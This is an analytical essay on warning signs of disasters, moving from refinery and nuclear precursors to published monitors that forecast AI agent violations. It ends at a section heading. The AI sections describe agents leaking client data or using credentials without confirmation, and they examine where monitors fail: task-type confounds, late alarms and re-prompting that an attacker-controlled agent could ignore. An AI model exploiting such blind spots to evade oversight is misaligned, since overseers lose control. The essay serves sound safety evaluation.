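Before March 2005, operators at Texas City had overfilled the tower 14 times in five years without an explosion. People who repeatedly break a rule without harm tend to come to see breaking it as normal, which safety researchers call "normalisation of deviance". This was easier at Texas City because the start-up procedure was out of date and managers let operators write "not applicable" beside any step and proceed another way.

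Fourteen harmless overfills are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each had carried a 10% chance of an explosion, there would still have been about a 23% chance of no explosion in all 14. Two start-ups since the beginning of 2003 should also have increased concern, because the pressure rose high enough that the relief valves probably opened. Anyone who counted these as successes was ignoring that the earlier protections had failed before the last one held.

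Warnings are also easier to neglect when serious incidents are rare. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager told plant managers that process safety was easy to ignore for that reason. The site completed 95% of its process safety actions on target in 2002 and 79% in 2004. The manager noted that this rate had fallen since 2003, when the company stopped using it to calculate bonuses.

Consultants surveyed 1,080 refinery employees in late 2004 and found an exceptional degree of fear of a catastrophe. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion contained a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. The warning was correct, but it covered the whole refinery, so it gave no reason to stop one start-up rather than another. The start-up records showed deviations at a particular tower, but the engineers and supervisors who could have looked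 at those records said they were unaware of the deviations.

### Four tiers of events

After the explosion, CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, and the United Steelworkers union develop standard indicators of process safety. API acknowledges that the industry had no standard measure until then. The result was API's *Recommended Practice 754*, first published in 2010 and now in its third edition, which sorts events into four tiers:

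- Tier 1: releases of material with greater consequences
- Tier 2: releases with lesser consequences
- Tier 3: challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve opening
- Tier 4: weaknesses in operating discipline and management, such as overdue safety repairs.

The Texas City explosion belongs in Tier 1. The earlier releases from the stack would fall in Tier 1 or 2, depending on their size. The start-ups that opened relief valves would fall in Tier 3, and the unfinished safety actions in Tier 4. The scheme does not include injury rates. Keim, who presented it to the CSB for API, repeated another inquiry's conclusion that excellent injury statistics are no indication of process safety.

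Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions and are suitable for public reporting. According to Keim, each company defines its own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4 and uses them internally. Outsiders can compare refineries by their past releases, but not by the signs that come earlier. This is partly reasonable, because refineries have different equipment, and one that diligently recorded every opening of a relief valve would look worse than one that didn't. But this practice makes it hard for anyone to learn which early signs predict accidents.

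### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

The most formal treatment of precursors is the Accident Sequence Precursor programme run by NRC, the US nuclear regulator. It began in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. As NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains, analysts estimate how likely each event was to end in damage to the reactor's core.

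For an event such as an emergency shutdown, the estimate is the conditional core damage probability. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given, assume that everything else could have failed at its usual rate, and add the probabilities of all the combinations of failures that would have damaged the core. Equipment that happened to work during the event therefore does little to lower the estimate. The result is p in the threshold rule, the chance of harm given what has already gone wrong.

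Some faults go unnoticed without causing an emergency. The analysts calculate how much such a fault raised the probability of core damage over the time it lasted. Suppose a broken backup generator adds 20 in a million to a reactor's yearly chance of core damage. The fault adds about 5 in a million if nobody notices it for 94 days, but less than 0.4 in a million if a test finds it within a week.

Only the 94-day fault reaches the one-in-a-million threshold for a precursor. NRC calls precursors that reach one in 10,000 "important" and those that reach one in 1,000 "significant", and reports the significant ones to Congress. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Reviewers set aside 141 of them and examined the other 24 more closely, and only nine were precursors. One more precursor came from an inspection,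 for a total of ten.

#### Two events at one plant

In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford nuclear plant caught fire and the reactor shut down automatically. Part of the safety equipment lost its outside power supply and switched to a diesel generator. The fire took 41 minutes to put out. Meanwhile, a fault in the water supply to the steam generators cooled the reactor too much, and the falling pressure triggered a signal for emergency injection.

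The NRC scored the Waterford fire at 6 in a million. To count as a precursor, an emergency shutdown must pass a stricter test than a hidden fault. It must score higher than a standard severe shutdown at the same plant, in which the reactor loses its normal means of removing heat and cannot recover them. That standard shutdown scores 18 in a million at Waterford, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

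The following October, one of Waterford's diesel generators failed during a routine 24-hour test. Nothing burned and the reactor was in no immediate danger, but NRC put the period of exposure at 94 days. Based on a preliminary assessment, it counted this failure as a precursor. Anyone ranking the two events by how alarming they looked would have reversed the order.

#### Are the scores right?

We can roughly check the scores against what happened later. NRC's list of significant precursors from 1969 to 2023 has 57 entries, and their scores add up to about 1.1 expected cases of core damage. There was one actual case, Three Mile Island, which NRC leaves off the list because the core was damaged.

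This agreement is encouraging, but one accident is a weak test, because it would still be unsurprising if all the scores were three times too high or too low. Two events also account for two-thirds of the total. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks, scored 40%. A 1978 event at Rancho Seco, in which faulty instruments gave operators wrong information about the water in a steam generator, scored 30%. Neither plant suffered core damage, so someone who looked only at outcomes would class both events with ordinary shutdowns.

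Long-run trends are harder to interpret. The NRC reports that precursors have become much rarer since 1969 and takes this as a sign that plants are safer. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, because the selection rules and risk models have changed often. The NRC acknowledges that its early reviewers probably missed some precursors and that its early calculations may have overstated others.

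The number of precursors recorded also depends on how hard people look. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed changes that could cut direct inspection hours at nuclear plants by 38% (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026). The Commission has since approved revisions to the inspection programme, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 were based on inspection findings, although plants had filed their own reports on nine of the ten, so most would probably have been found anyway. Still, if the count falls in the next few years, it will be difficult to tell whether plants have become safer or inspectors have missed more.

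### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a very similar sequence of failures began at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* reports that on 24 September 1977 a false signal cut off the water to one of the plant's steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened and closed nine times to reduce it, then stuck open and let coolant escape.

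The operator shut the reactor down, and within six minutes the coolant had reached its boiling point. But the gauge on the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the coolant, showed the water level rising to its maximum, so the system appeared full while it was losing water. After about 25 minutes the operator realised a valve was open and closed another valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and suffered no core damage.

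The corrective actions dealt with that plant's equipment. The company installed a missing relay in the valve's control circuit, monitored for false signals and planned more alarms. None of this would help operators at other plants who saw the same misleading gauge.

Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, tried to pass on the wider lesson. Devanney recounts in *A Little Background* that Joe Kelly circulated a memo in November 1977 suggesting that the company tell its customers about the event. A colleague replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out all right. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo asking for more precise instructions to operators, but it got lost between departments. Relief valves had stuck open at the company's plants nine times before the accident,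 and the company did not tell its customers about those failures either.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. This reactor was close to full power. The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser and cut back the emergency injection of water, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the September 1977 event, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events started in almost exactly the same way.

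#### Why the event scored so low

NRC scored the Davis-Besse event at a one in 1,000 probability of core damage, which ties it for the lowest score among the 57 significant precursors. The event had no score before Three Mile Island because the scoring programme did not yet exist. Analysts calculate such scores by combining probabilities, as a simplified example with invented inputs shows. Suppose that operators fail to notice the stuck valve in one case out of 20, and that emergency injection fails in one case out of 50. If both must happen for the core to be damaged, the probability is 1/20 × 1/50, or one in 1,000.

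Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Here the misleading gauge could cause both, by hiding the leak and by making the operators think the reactor had too much water. If every crew that missed the valve also turned off the injection, the probability of both would be one in 20, which is 50 times higher. So the most important lesson from Davis-Besse was how a crew would misread the instruments, which would have been left out of a calculation that treated the failures as independent.

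The list also shows that a precursor at one plant can be evidence of danger at others. Davis-Besse accounts for seven of the 57 entries, including three in the last four months of 1977, but the accident happened at a different plant, in Pennsylvania. Fixing only the plant that had the near miss left the same danger at others with similar equipment and training.

In December 2005, less than nine months after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, operators at the company's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up. As at Texas City, the outlet valve was closed and a level gauge had failed. Liquid got into the fuel system, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

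### Small events as predictors of large ones

Safety managers often picture accidents as a pyramid, with many minor events at the bottom and a few disasters at the top. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an insurance engineer who proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, applies the pyramid to API's four tiers and suggests that more frequent minor events might mean a major one is imminent.

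Using minor events to forecast major ones makes sense when both share a cause. An overfilled tower that opens its relief valves is a milder version of one that floods the stack. But twisted ankles and explosions have different causes, and in the Texas City records injuries and leaks moved in opposite directions, so an accident pyramid that combines them is useless for forecasting explosions.

A fixed ratio is a much stronger claim, and the nuclear records don't support it. Sattison gives the number of precursors in each range of scores for every year. For 1990 and 1991, when NRC used the same risk models and the same method of selecting events, the figures are:

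| Chance of core damage | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 8 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 28 |

The total stayed the same while the number in the two most serious groups rose from 6 to 14. In 1991 the pyramid was nearly upside down. Some of the change could be chance, since the numbers are small, and the bottom of the pyramid is missing because NRC doesn't count events below one in a million. But a manager who tracked only the total would have missed that year's increase in serious events. The count was also a poor guide to risk in the last decade, since two of the 74 precursors NRC recorded from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk.

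#### Following indicators forward

A proper test would record an indicator at many plants, wait, and see whether the plants with worse figures had more disasters. This is difficult because disasters are rare. If half the plants had worse figures and twice the explosion risk of the others, researchers would need about 70 explosions to detect the difference reliably. If each refinery has an explosion every 500 years on average, 150 refineries would take more than two centuries to produce that many.

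Researchers can instead use smaller releases as the outcome, because these are common enough to study within a few years. This would show whether a Tier 3 or 4 indicator predicts Tier 2 events, but applying the result to Tier 1 events again requires assuming that small and large events share their causes. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, trains plants to run a similar test on their own data. The course outline in its *Process Safety Metrics* includes checking each Tier 3 and 4 indicator for its "leading value". An indicator that fails the check is worth dropping, since collecting the data takes time that staff could spend on repairs.

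### What accident reports leave out

Reports on explosions, like the crash reports on teenage drivers, leave out the times when the same warnings were not followed by an accident, so they cannot be used to calculate a false-positive rate. If every refinery in the world overfilled its towers and only one exploded, the report on that one would still describe a clear series of warnings.

The Texas City start-up records are unusually helpful because they include harmless cases. The liquid level rose above the gauge's range in 15 start-ups, one of which ended in an explosion, giving this sign a precision of about 7%. It was also present in 14 of the 18 harmless start-ups, a false-positive rate of 78%. A level that stayed out of range for more than an hour was a better sign, with a precision of 12.5% and a false-positive rate of 39%. Both precision figures are too high because the CSB examined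 this unit only after it had exploded. Including units elsewhere that were operated the same way without exploding would lower them.

Hindsight bias is also a problem. The refinery had 30 process units, each with its own faults and overdue repairs, and a manager in 2004 didn't know which would matter. Dunn's memo looks like an obvious warning now, but to judge how much it stood out at the time, we would need to know how many equally urgent memos Babcock & Wilcox's engineers wrote about dangers that never materialised.

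Even warning signs with low precision can justify action. CSB puts the financial losses from the explosion at more than $1.5 billion. Suppose that a second level gauge and an automatic cut-off would have cost $1 million and averted half of that loss. Under the threshold rule, BP should have installed them if the chance of such an explosion over the life of the equipment was above one in 750. The refinery made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, so closing it for a month would have cost roughly $80 million, and the chance would have had to be about 11% to justify that. The overfilled start-ups therefore justified fixing the tower, but probably not closing the refinery.

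### What plants do about a precursor

A plant's main responses to a precursor are to investigate it, restore the weakened safeguard or stop the process. Investigation is the least disruptive, but it prevents nothing unless somebody acts on the findings. At the end of 2004, the Texas City refinery had completed only 33% of the actions its process safety investigations called for.

Nuclear plants' operating rules usually set a deadline for restoring safety equipment that is out of service, and a plant that misses it generally has to shut the reactor down. In December 2023, a false signal at the Hatch plant in Georgia disabled a system that injects cooling water at high pressure. The rules allowed 14 days for repairs, and the plant restored the system in about four hours. The reactor could keep running in the meantime because other cooling systems were available.

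This arrangement also limits the harm from false alarms. A month earlier, staff at the Dresden plant in Illinois had found air in the pipes of a similar system. They declared it out of service and cleared the air, and it was available again 38 minutes after the discovery. Engineers later determined that the system would have worked even with the air in it.

The deadline means nobody has to argue about the probability of an accident while a safeguard is broken. Experts decide how long the plant can tolerate each fault in advance, when they have time to think and no production target to meet that day. At Texas City, by contrast, workers told the consultants that dangerous conditions persisted even after workers had pointed them out, because managers said the unit could not "come down now".

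Stopping is much easier to justify before a plant starts up than when it is running well. Henry Kister, a distillation tower expert cited by the CSB, advises against starting up a tower without a reliable level reading. Before the startup at Texas City, staff had reported faults in the tower's level gauge, the sight glass used for visual checks, and a pressure control valve. Anyone who knew of these faults could have seen, without predicting an explosion, that operators would be filling the tower without knowing how full it was. The unit was already shut down for maintenance, so waiting for repairs would have delayed the startup but not required an emergency shutdown.

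## Monitors that forecast an AI agent's violation from its steps so far

Nobody at Texas City compared the start-up in progress with the 18 before it. Software can make that comparison for an AI agent after every step, if someone has recorded enough earlier runs and how each one ended. The monitor identifies the current run's state, estimates how often runs in that state go on to a violation, and raises an alarm if the estimate is too high. Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift is the easiest of these monitors to follow because we can redo its forecasts by hand.

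### Forecasting the next five steps

SafetyDrift grades a run by its data, its tools and its reversibility. Data has five grades, from none to credentials such as passwords. Tools have four grades (reading, writing files, running code and using the network), and reversibility has three, based on whether anyone could undo the agent's actions.

The grades for data and tools can rise but not fall. An agent that has read a password file stays at the top grade for data even if it only corrects typos for the next ten steps.

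These grades make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign each combination one of the five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". A run that reads credentials is "elevated", and one that also runs code is "critical". Using the network irreversibly after reading sensitive data or credentials counts as a violation. A run that reaches "violated" stays there, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

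Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, five to ten times each, which gave them 357 runs. In 285 of these they counted how often a run at each level moved to each other level on the next step:

| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 0.5% | 13% |
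| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

SafetyDrift treats the run as a Markov chain, which means that only the current level affects what happens next, so we can forecast several steps ahead by applying the table repeatedly. After one step, a run that starts at "mild" has a 13% chance of having reached a violation, a 13% chance of being at "elevated" and a 74% chance of still being at "mild". On the second step, 13% of the runs still at "mild" and 7% of those at "elevated" reach a violation, which adds about 10.5 points and brings the total to 23.5%. The total rises to 32% after three steps, 39% after four and about 45% after five. The paper's figure for five steps is 46.3%, and the small difference presumably comes from rounding in the table.

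A forecast with no time limit would be useless because the chain predicts that every agent will eventually commit a violation. At every level, an agent has some chance of moving closer to a violation and no chance of moving back. Real agents finish their task and stop, so the monitor forecasts only a few steps ahead.

The table also shows that a run at "mild" is more likely to reach a violation within five steps than a run at "critical", where the probability is 29.5%. This happens because the table mixes different kinds of task. Mild levels come disproportionately from communication tasks, which often end in a violation. Critical levels also occur in technical work, where an agent may hold a password and run code for a whole session without sending anything to anyone.

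Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore made a separate table for each of four kinds of task. In communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85.1% for an agent at the "mild" level and 96.9% for one at "elevated". In data handling it was between 56% and 67% at every level, and in system administration and code debugging it was always below 5%. They call a level with a chance above 85% a "point of no return". The name is slightly misleading, because the email hasn't gone out at that point and a person who holds it can still prevent the whole loss.

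The finished monitor needs the kind of task as an input, and it raises an alarm when the forecast passes a threshold. On the 72 runs that Dhodapkar and Pishori had set aside for testing, it flagged 94.7% of those that ended in a violation and 11.8% of the safe ones, with an average of 3.7 steps of warning. They also had a language model, Claude Haiku, judge each step separately, and it caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. When Haiku was also shown the three most recent actions, those figures rose to 57.9% and 47.1%.

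### How much the kind of task explains

These results look excellent until we see how the violations were spread across the four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Runs | Ended in a violation | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

Flagging every communication and data-handling task before the agent takes its first step would work as well as the monitor and give the longest possible warning. By our arithmetic on all 357 runs, this rule would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%).

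The monitor may have flagged exactly the same runs. The test set was a fifth of the data, with task types and outcomes in the same proportions as the full data, so it should contain about 36 violations and 4 safe runs from communication and data handling. The monitor's percentages correspond to flagging 36 violations and 4 safe runs.

Dhodapkar and Pishori found that a threshold of 40% to 50% gave a good balance. At every level, the forecast for data handling is above 50% and the forecasts for technical work are below 5%. A threshold in that range therefore flags all data-handling runs and no technical ones, whatever the agent does. A version of the monitor that also used the previous level produced identical test results, as we would expect if the levels hardly mattered.

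The labels make the problem worse because they ignore what an email contained. If a task requires the agent to read client files and then write to the client, every run that completes it can count as a violation, however careful the agent was. The 100% rate in communication tasks may therefore reflect the task design. The comparison with Haiku may also be unfair, because the scoring would count it as a miss if Haiku correctly approved a clean email.

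It is still useful to know that some kinds of task usually lead to a risky email. A company could require approval for all outgoing mail in those tasks, without needing a forecast. To show that watching the steps helps, a monitor would have to separate the 80 data-handling runs that ended in a violation from the 20 that didn't. SafetyDrift's test set has only about four of those safe runs, too few to show whether watching the steps helps.

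### Halting the agent or prompting it to reconsider

ProbGuard, first posted as Pro2Guard, also uses a Markov chain, but a human expert chooses which facts to track for each use. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor tracks whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the ten minutes are up. In the recorded runs, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases (about 17%).

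Thirty or so recorded runs will not include everything that could happen. For household tasks, ProbGuard therefore adds one imaginary observation of each transition the expert considers possible. If a state had three possible successors and one of them never occurred in 30 visits, its probability would be 1/33, or about 3%, instead of zero.

At each step the monitor calculates the chance that the run will stay safe from then on, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. It can halt the agent, or it can add a warning to the agent's prompt that gives the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that caused the concern. The agent then decides what to do. Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

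| Response | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Re-prompt if the chance of staying safe is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Halt if it is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt if it is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt if it is below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. The strictest form of halting cut it by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer than a fifth as many tasks as before.

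Re-prompting beats halting at 50% on both measures. Stricter halting, at 70%, prevents about 9 more unsafe runs per 100 than re-prompting but completes about 27 fewer tasks, so it is the better choice only if an unsafe run is more than about three times as bad as an unfinished task. A kitchen fire is much worse than a late dinner, but if the agent is halted with the stove on, somebody still has to turn it off. Re-prompting relies on the agent to act on the warning, which is reasonable for a careless agent but not for one that an attacker controls.

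#### Long warnings and false alarms on the road

Wang and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. They tested it on seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, and on safe scenarios to count false alarms:

| Alarm if the chance of staying safe is below | Shortest and longest warning | False alarms in safe scenarios |
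|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 and 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 and 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 and 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning came at a setting that also flagged every safe scenario. At the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. In one collision scenario, the warning came 0.34 seconds ahead, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels less than 5 metres.

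Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strictness of the higher thresholds and partly to errors in the estimated probabilities. I suspect the base rate also contributed, because they took the violating scenarios from a tool that generates traffic violations. In one of these scenarios, a difficult left turn, the monitor estimated a 47% collision risk for a slow-moving car even when no vehicle or pedestrian with priority was ahead. A forecast learned from such scenarios will greatly overestimate the risk in ordinary driving.

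With enough recorded runs, ProbGuard can in principle guarantee with 95% confidence that its estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth. Wang and colleagues calculate that this would take 185 to 1,016 runs in driving and 530 to about 100,000 in household tasks, where they wanted a stronger form of guarantee. They used 30 per scenario or task, so the guarantee doesn't cover their experiments. The guarantee also assumes that the expert chose the right facts to track. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates ProbGuard and similar monitors as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but warns that their guarantees reach only one or a few steps ahead.

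### Learning the warning signs from examples

SafetyDrift and ProbGuard can only respond to signs that somebody thought of in advance. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the monitor learn the signs from runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. A separate language model, the observer, reads the run as it unfolds. At each of the agent's actions, the monitor compares the observer's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally as it reads, with eight recurring patterns learned from earlier runs. The monitor then updates a running summary and estimates the chance that the run will end unsafely. Because the observer is separate from the agent, a company can use TRACES without access to the agent's internals.

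Labelling every step by hand would be slow, and often nobody could say which step made the run unsafe. Li and colleagues therefore give each run a single label. They train the monitor to score every step of a safe run close to zero. For an unsafe run, they give early steps less weight than later ones, because the first steps are often harmless. They also penalise the monitor if its score fails to rise between an early step and a later one.

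They compared this with two simpler versions on ATBench, a collection of runs in which agents use tools, about half of them unsafe. We converted their percentages to the counts below using the test set's 200 runs. In the last column, we calculated what the precision would be if only one run in 100 were unsafe.

| Version | Unsafe runs flagged before the last step, out of 99 | Safe runs flagged before the last step, out of 101 | Precision | Precision at a 1% base rate |
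|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each step separately | 23 | 1 | 96% | 19% |
| Full TRACES | 41 | 13 | 76% | 3% |
| Learns that every step of an unsafe run is unsafe | 86 | 66 | 57% | 1% |

The best version depends on what a company does with flagged runs. A company that only picks runs for a quick automatic check might accept 66 false alarms to catch 86 unsafe runs. One that halts every flagged run would probably prefer the version that scores steps separately, which raised one false alarm, though that is too few to estimate its false-positive rate well.

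Full TRACES recognised 91 of the 99 unsafe runs once it had seen every step, so it identified at least 50 of them only at the last step. Its early warnings could be useful. In one run, an agent looked up business contacts, copied personal details into a customer database, used access tokens for increasingly sensitive operations and finally opened a checkout session without asking for confirmation. The risk score rose sharply at step 6 of 10, before the checkout.

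The learned signs don't transfer perfectly. Li and colleagues trained TRACES on ATBench and tested it on the safety cases in another benchmark. It flagged 54.2% of unsafe runs early, compared with 34.5% for a version trained on the second benchmark. They describe this as an improvement, but accuracy on complete runs was 69.3% instead of 81.6%, while recall was almost unchanged, so the transferred monitor flagged many more safe runs. Dubey's monitor had the same problem when applied to a new language model.

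#### Holding and blocking

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ties the response to the kind of warning. Before the agent carries out each action, the monitor predicts a compressed description of the situation that would follow. It derives two scores from this description, one for whether the action is hazardous in itself and one for whether the run is drifting towards a hazard. The monitor blocks the action if the immediate hazard score is high, and holds it if that score is lower but the combined evidence is strong.

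The drift score is noisy, so the monitor takes two averages of it, one over a recent window of steps and one that gradually forgets older steps. It then combines these averages with the immediate score in a way that lets several weak signs add up. With full weight on each, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 give

$$1 - (1-0.2)(1-0.3)(1-0.3) \approx 0.61$$

The combined score would be the right probability if the three scores came from independent evidence, but two of them are averages of the same numbers. Lin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by setting the thresholds based on the scores of safe runs. The combined score then doesn't have to be a true probability, as long as few safe runs reach the threshold.

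On recorded long runs that ended in a hazard, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of cases, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. In a test on running agents, it achieved a safety rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of task utility. The tests differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the change from recordings to running agents. But recordings can only show whether the alarm came in time, while a live test also shows whether the intervention worked.

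### Why a good ranking can give poor alarms

Researchers often score a monitor by how well it ranks steps from low to high risk. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the monitor of the same name on four kinds of agent task. Their results show how misleading such a score can be.

Agents record their work in many formats, so before training, PrefixGuard uses a language model once to determine how to sort the records into standard fields, such as the action, the tool and the result. A small neural network then assigns each step to one of 16 or 32 types of event, and another network uses the sequence of events to estimate the chance that the agent will fail its task within a few steps.

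People can't easily inspect a neural network, so Huang and colleagues also convert the monitor into a finite-state machine, which consists of states, each with its own risk, and rules for which event leads to which state. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the risk was 52% in a state covering agents that clicked repeatedly without typing, and 8.5% in one covering agents that backed out of several pages in a row. In a later revision of the work, the machines kept about 91% of the neural network's ranking score on average.

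That ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the monitor's average precision as the threshold falls. The best versions in the first release scored 0.900 on WebArena, 0.710 on τ²-Bench (customer service), 0.533 on SkillsBench (coding) and 0.557 on TerminalBench (command-line work). GPT-5.4 mini judged the same kind of partial runs without any training examples and scored 0.407 on WebArena and lower on the other three benchmarks.

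These scores aren't comparable across tasks, because random guessing scores the share of steps that really do come shortly before a failure. The revised results make this clear. The monitor's target here was a failure within three steps, and Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms in about 10% of successful runs:

| Tasks | Score from guessing | Ranking score | False alarms | Failed runs flagged before the last step | Average lead, as a share of the run |
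|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.30 | 0.836 | 7.4% | 51% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 0.09 | 0.699 | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench | 0.09 | 0.591 | 9.0% | 74% | 5.9% |
| TerminalBench | 0.07 | 0.556 | 9.5% | 96% | 22.4% |

The monitor's ranking score is best on WebArena, where its alarms are worst, and lowest on TerminalBench, where its alarms have the longest lead. The contrast was even sharper in the first release, where Huang and colleagues found that the monitor flagged 28.7% of failed WebArena runs, and only 0.7% early, at a false-alarm rate of about 8%.

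The difference has two causes. Many WebArena failures look like successful runs until near the end, so no monitor that sees only the steps so far could recognise them early. A monitor still gets a high ranking score for recognising a failing run in its last few steps, when little is left to prevent.

The other reason is that the ranking score is calculated over steps, while the false-alarm rate is calculated over whole runs. A successful run counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags even one of its steps. WebArena runs average about nine steps. If false alarms occurred independently at each step, the monitor could raise them on only about 1.2% of steps to stay below 10% of runs. That requires a high threshold, which the weak early signs don't reach.

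#### Looking further ahead

Huang and colleagues also trained the monitor to predict failure at any later point in the run. On WebArena, the share of failed runs flagged before the last step rose from 51% to 66%, and the average lead rose from 3.5% to 40% of the run. False alarms increased only from 7.4% to 9.1%.

This monitor may have the same weakness as SafetyDrift. About 78% of all WebArena runs fail, and every task in the test set also appears in the training set. The monitor could therefore raise an early alarm because it recognises a task that agents usually fail, without detecting anything wrong in the run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks. Even without new tasks, it would help to compare the monitor with a baseline that predicts each run's outcome from that task's failure rate in the training data.

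### Failing a task is not the same as doing harm

PrefixGuard predicts whether an agent will fail its task, not whether it will cause harm. The office assistant that emails raw customer records to the team has done what the user asked, so a monitor that predicts task failure would not be expected to flag it. An agent that gets stuck on a shopping site fails its task but harms nobody.

Task failure was a weak sign of a rule violation in one of Huang and colleagues' experiments. They checked 359 customer-service runs in a simulated shop against five rules, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. Of the 94 runs that failed the task, 19 (about 20%) broke at least one rule, compared with 21 (about 8%) of the 265 that completed it. Even a perfect forecast of task failure would therefore have caught only 19 of the 40 rule-breaking runs, while flagging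 75 of the 319 that broke none.

Forecasts of task failure can still save money. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to stop runs early when they are likely to fail. Its probes are simple statistical models trained to predict failure from the agent's internal activity. For one agent on a crafting game, the probe rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one 86% of the time after a single round. Across the paper's tests, a monitor that used only outward signs, such as error messages and answer length, was barely better than guessing at that stage. It became informative only after three or four rounds, when more than a third of the runs had already finished.

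The main harm from a false alarm here is that it stops a run that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues let the user choose what share of successful runs to keep. With a target of 90%, stopping early cut the text the agents generated by 25% to 60%, depending on the agent and the task. With a target of 95%, the reduction was 14% to 45%. The agents were small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, so the reductions may differ for the much larger models that companies use.

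Their monitor checks each run up to six times, so its mistakes can accumulate. If each check lets 98% of successful runs continue, all six together could let 98% continue if the same runs fail every check, but only 88% if each check stops different runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore choose the thresholds jointly, so that the checks together meet the target for the whole run. The same problem can affect any monitor that checks an agent at every step, including those that look for harm.

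They also calculate how many successful runs it takes to show that a monitor meets a target. If a monitor spares 99% of successful runs, the chance that it spares n in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So even if the monitor spares every successful run in testing, we need 299 of them to be 95% confident that its true rate is at least 99%. For a target of 98%, we need 149.

We can apply this calculation to harm by counting the harmful runs a monitor catches instead of the successful runs it spares. To be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 99% of harmful runs, we would have to test it on 299 of them without a miss. A target of 99.9% would require nearly 3,000 harmful runs. SafetyDrift's test set had 38 runs that ended in a violation. Even if the monitor had caught all of them, we could be 95% confident only that it catches at least about 92% of harmful runs.

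## Benchmarks that measure how early a monitor is right

Evaluations of the monitors described so far mostly used the developers' own definitions of an early warning. For example, Dhodapkar and Pishori counted alarms before the violation, while Huang and colleagues counted alarms before the last step of a failed run. Public benchmarks let researchers compare monitors on the same runs, but the two best suited to measuring how early a monitor is right, PreAct-Bench and StepShield, define "early" in nearly opposite ways.

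### Forecasting from steps that look ordinary

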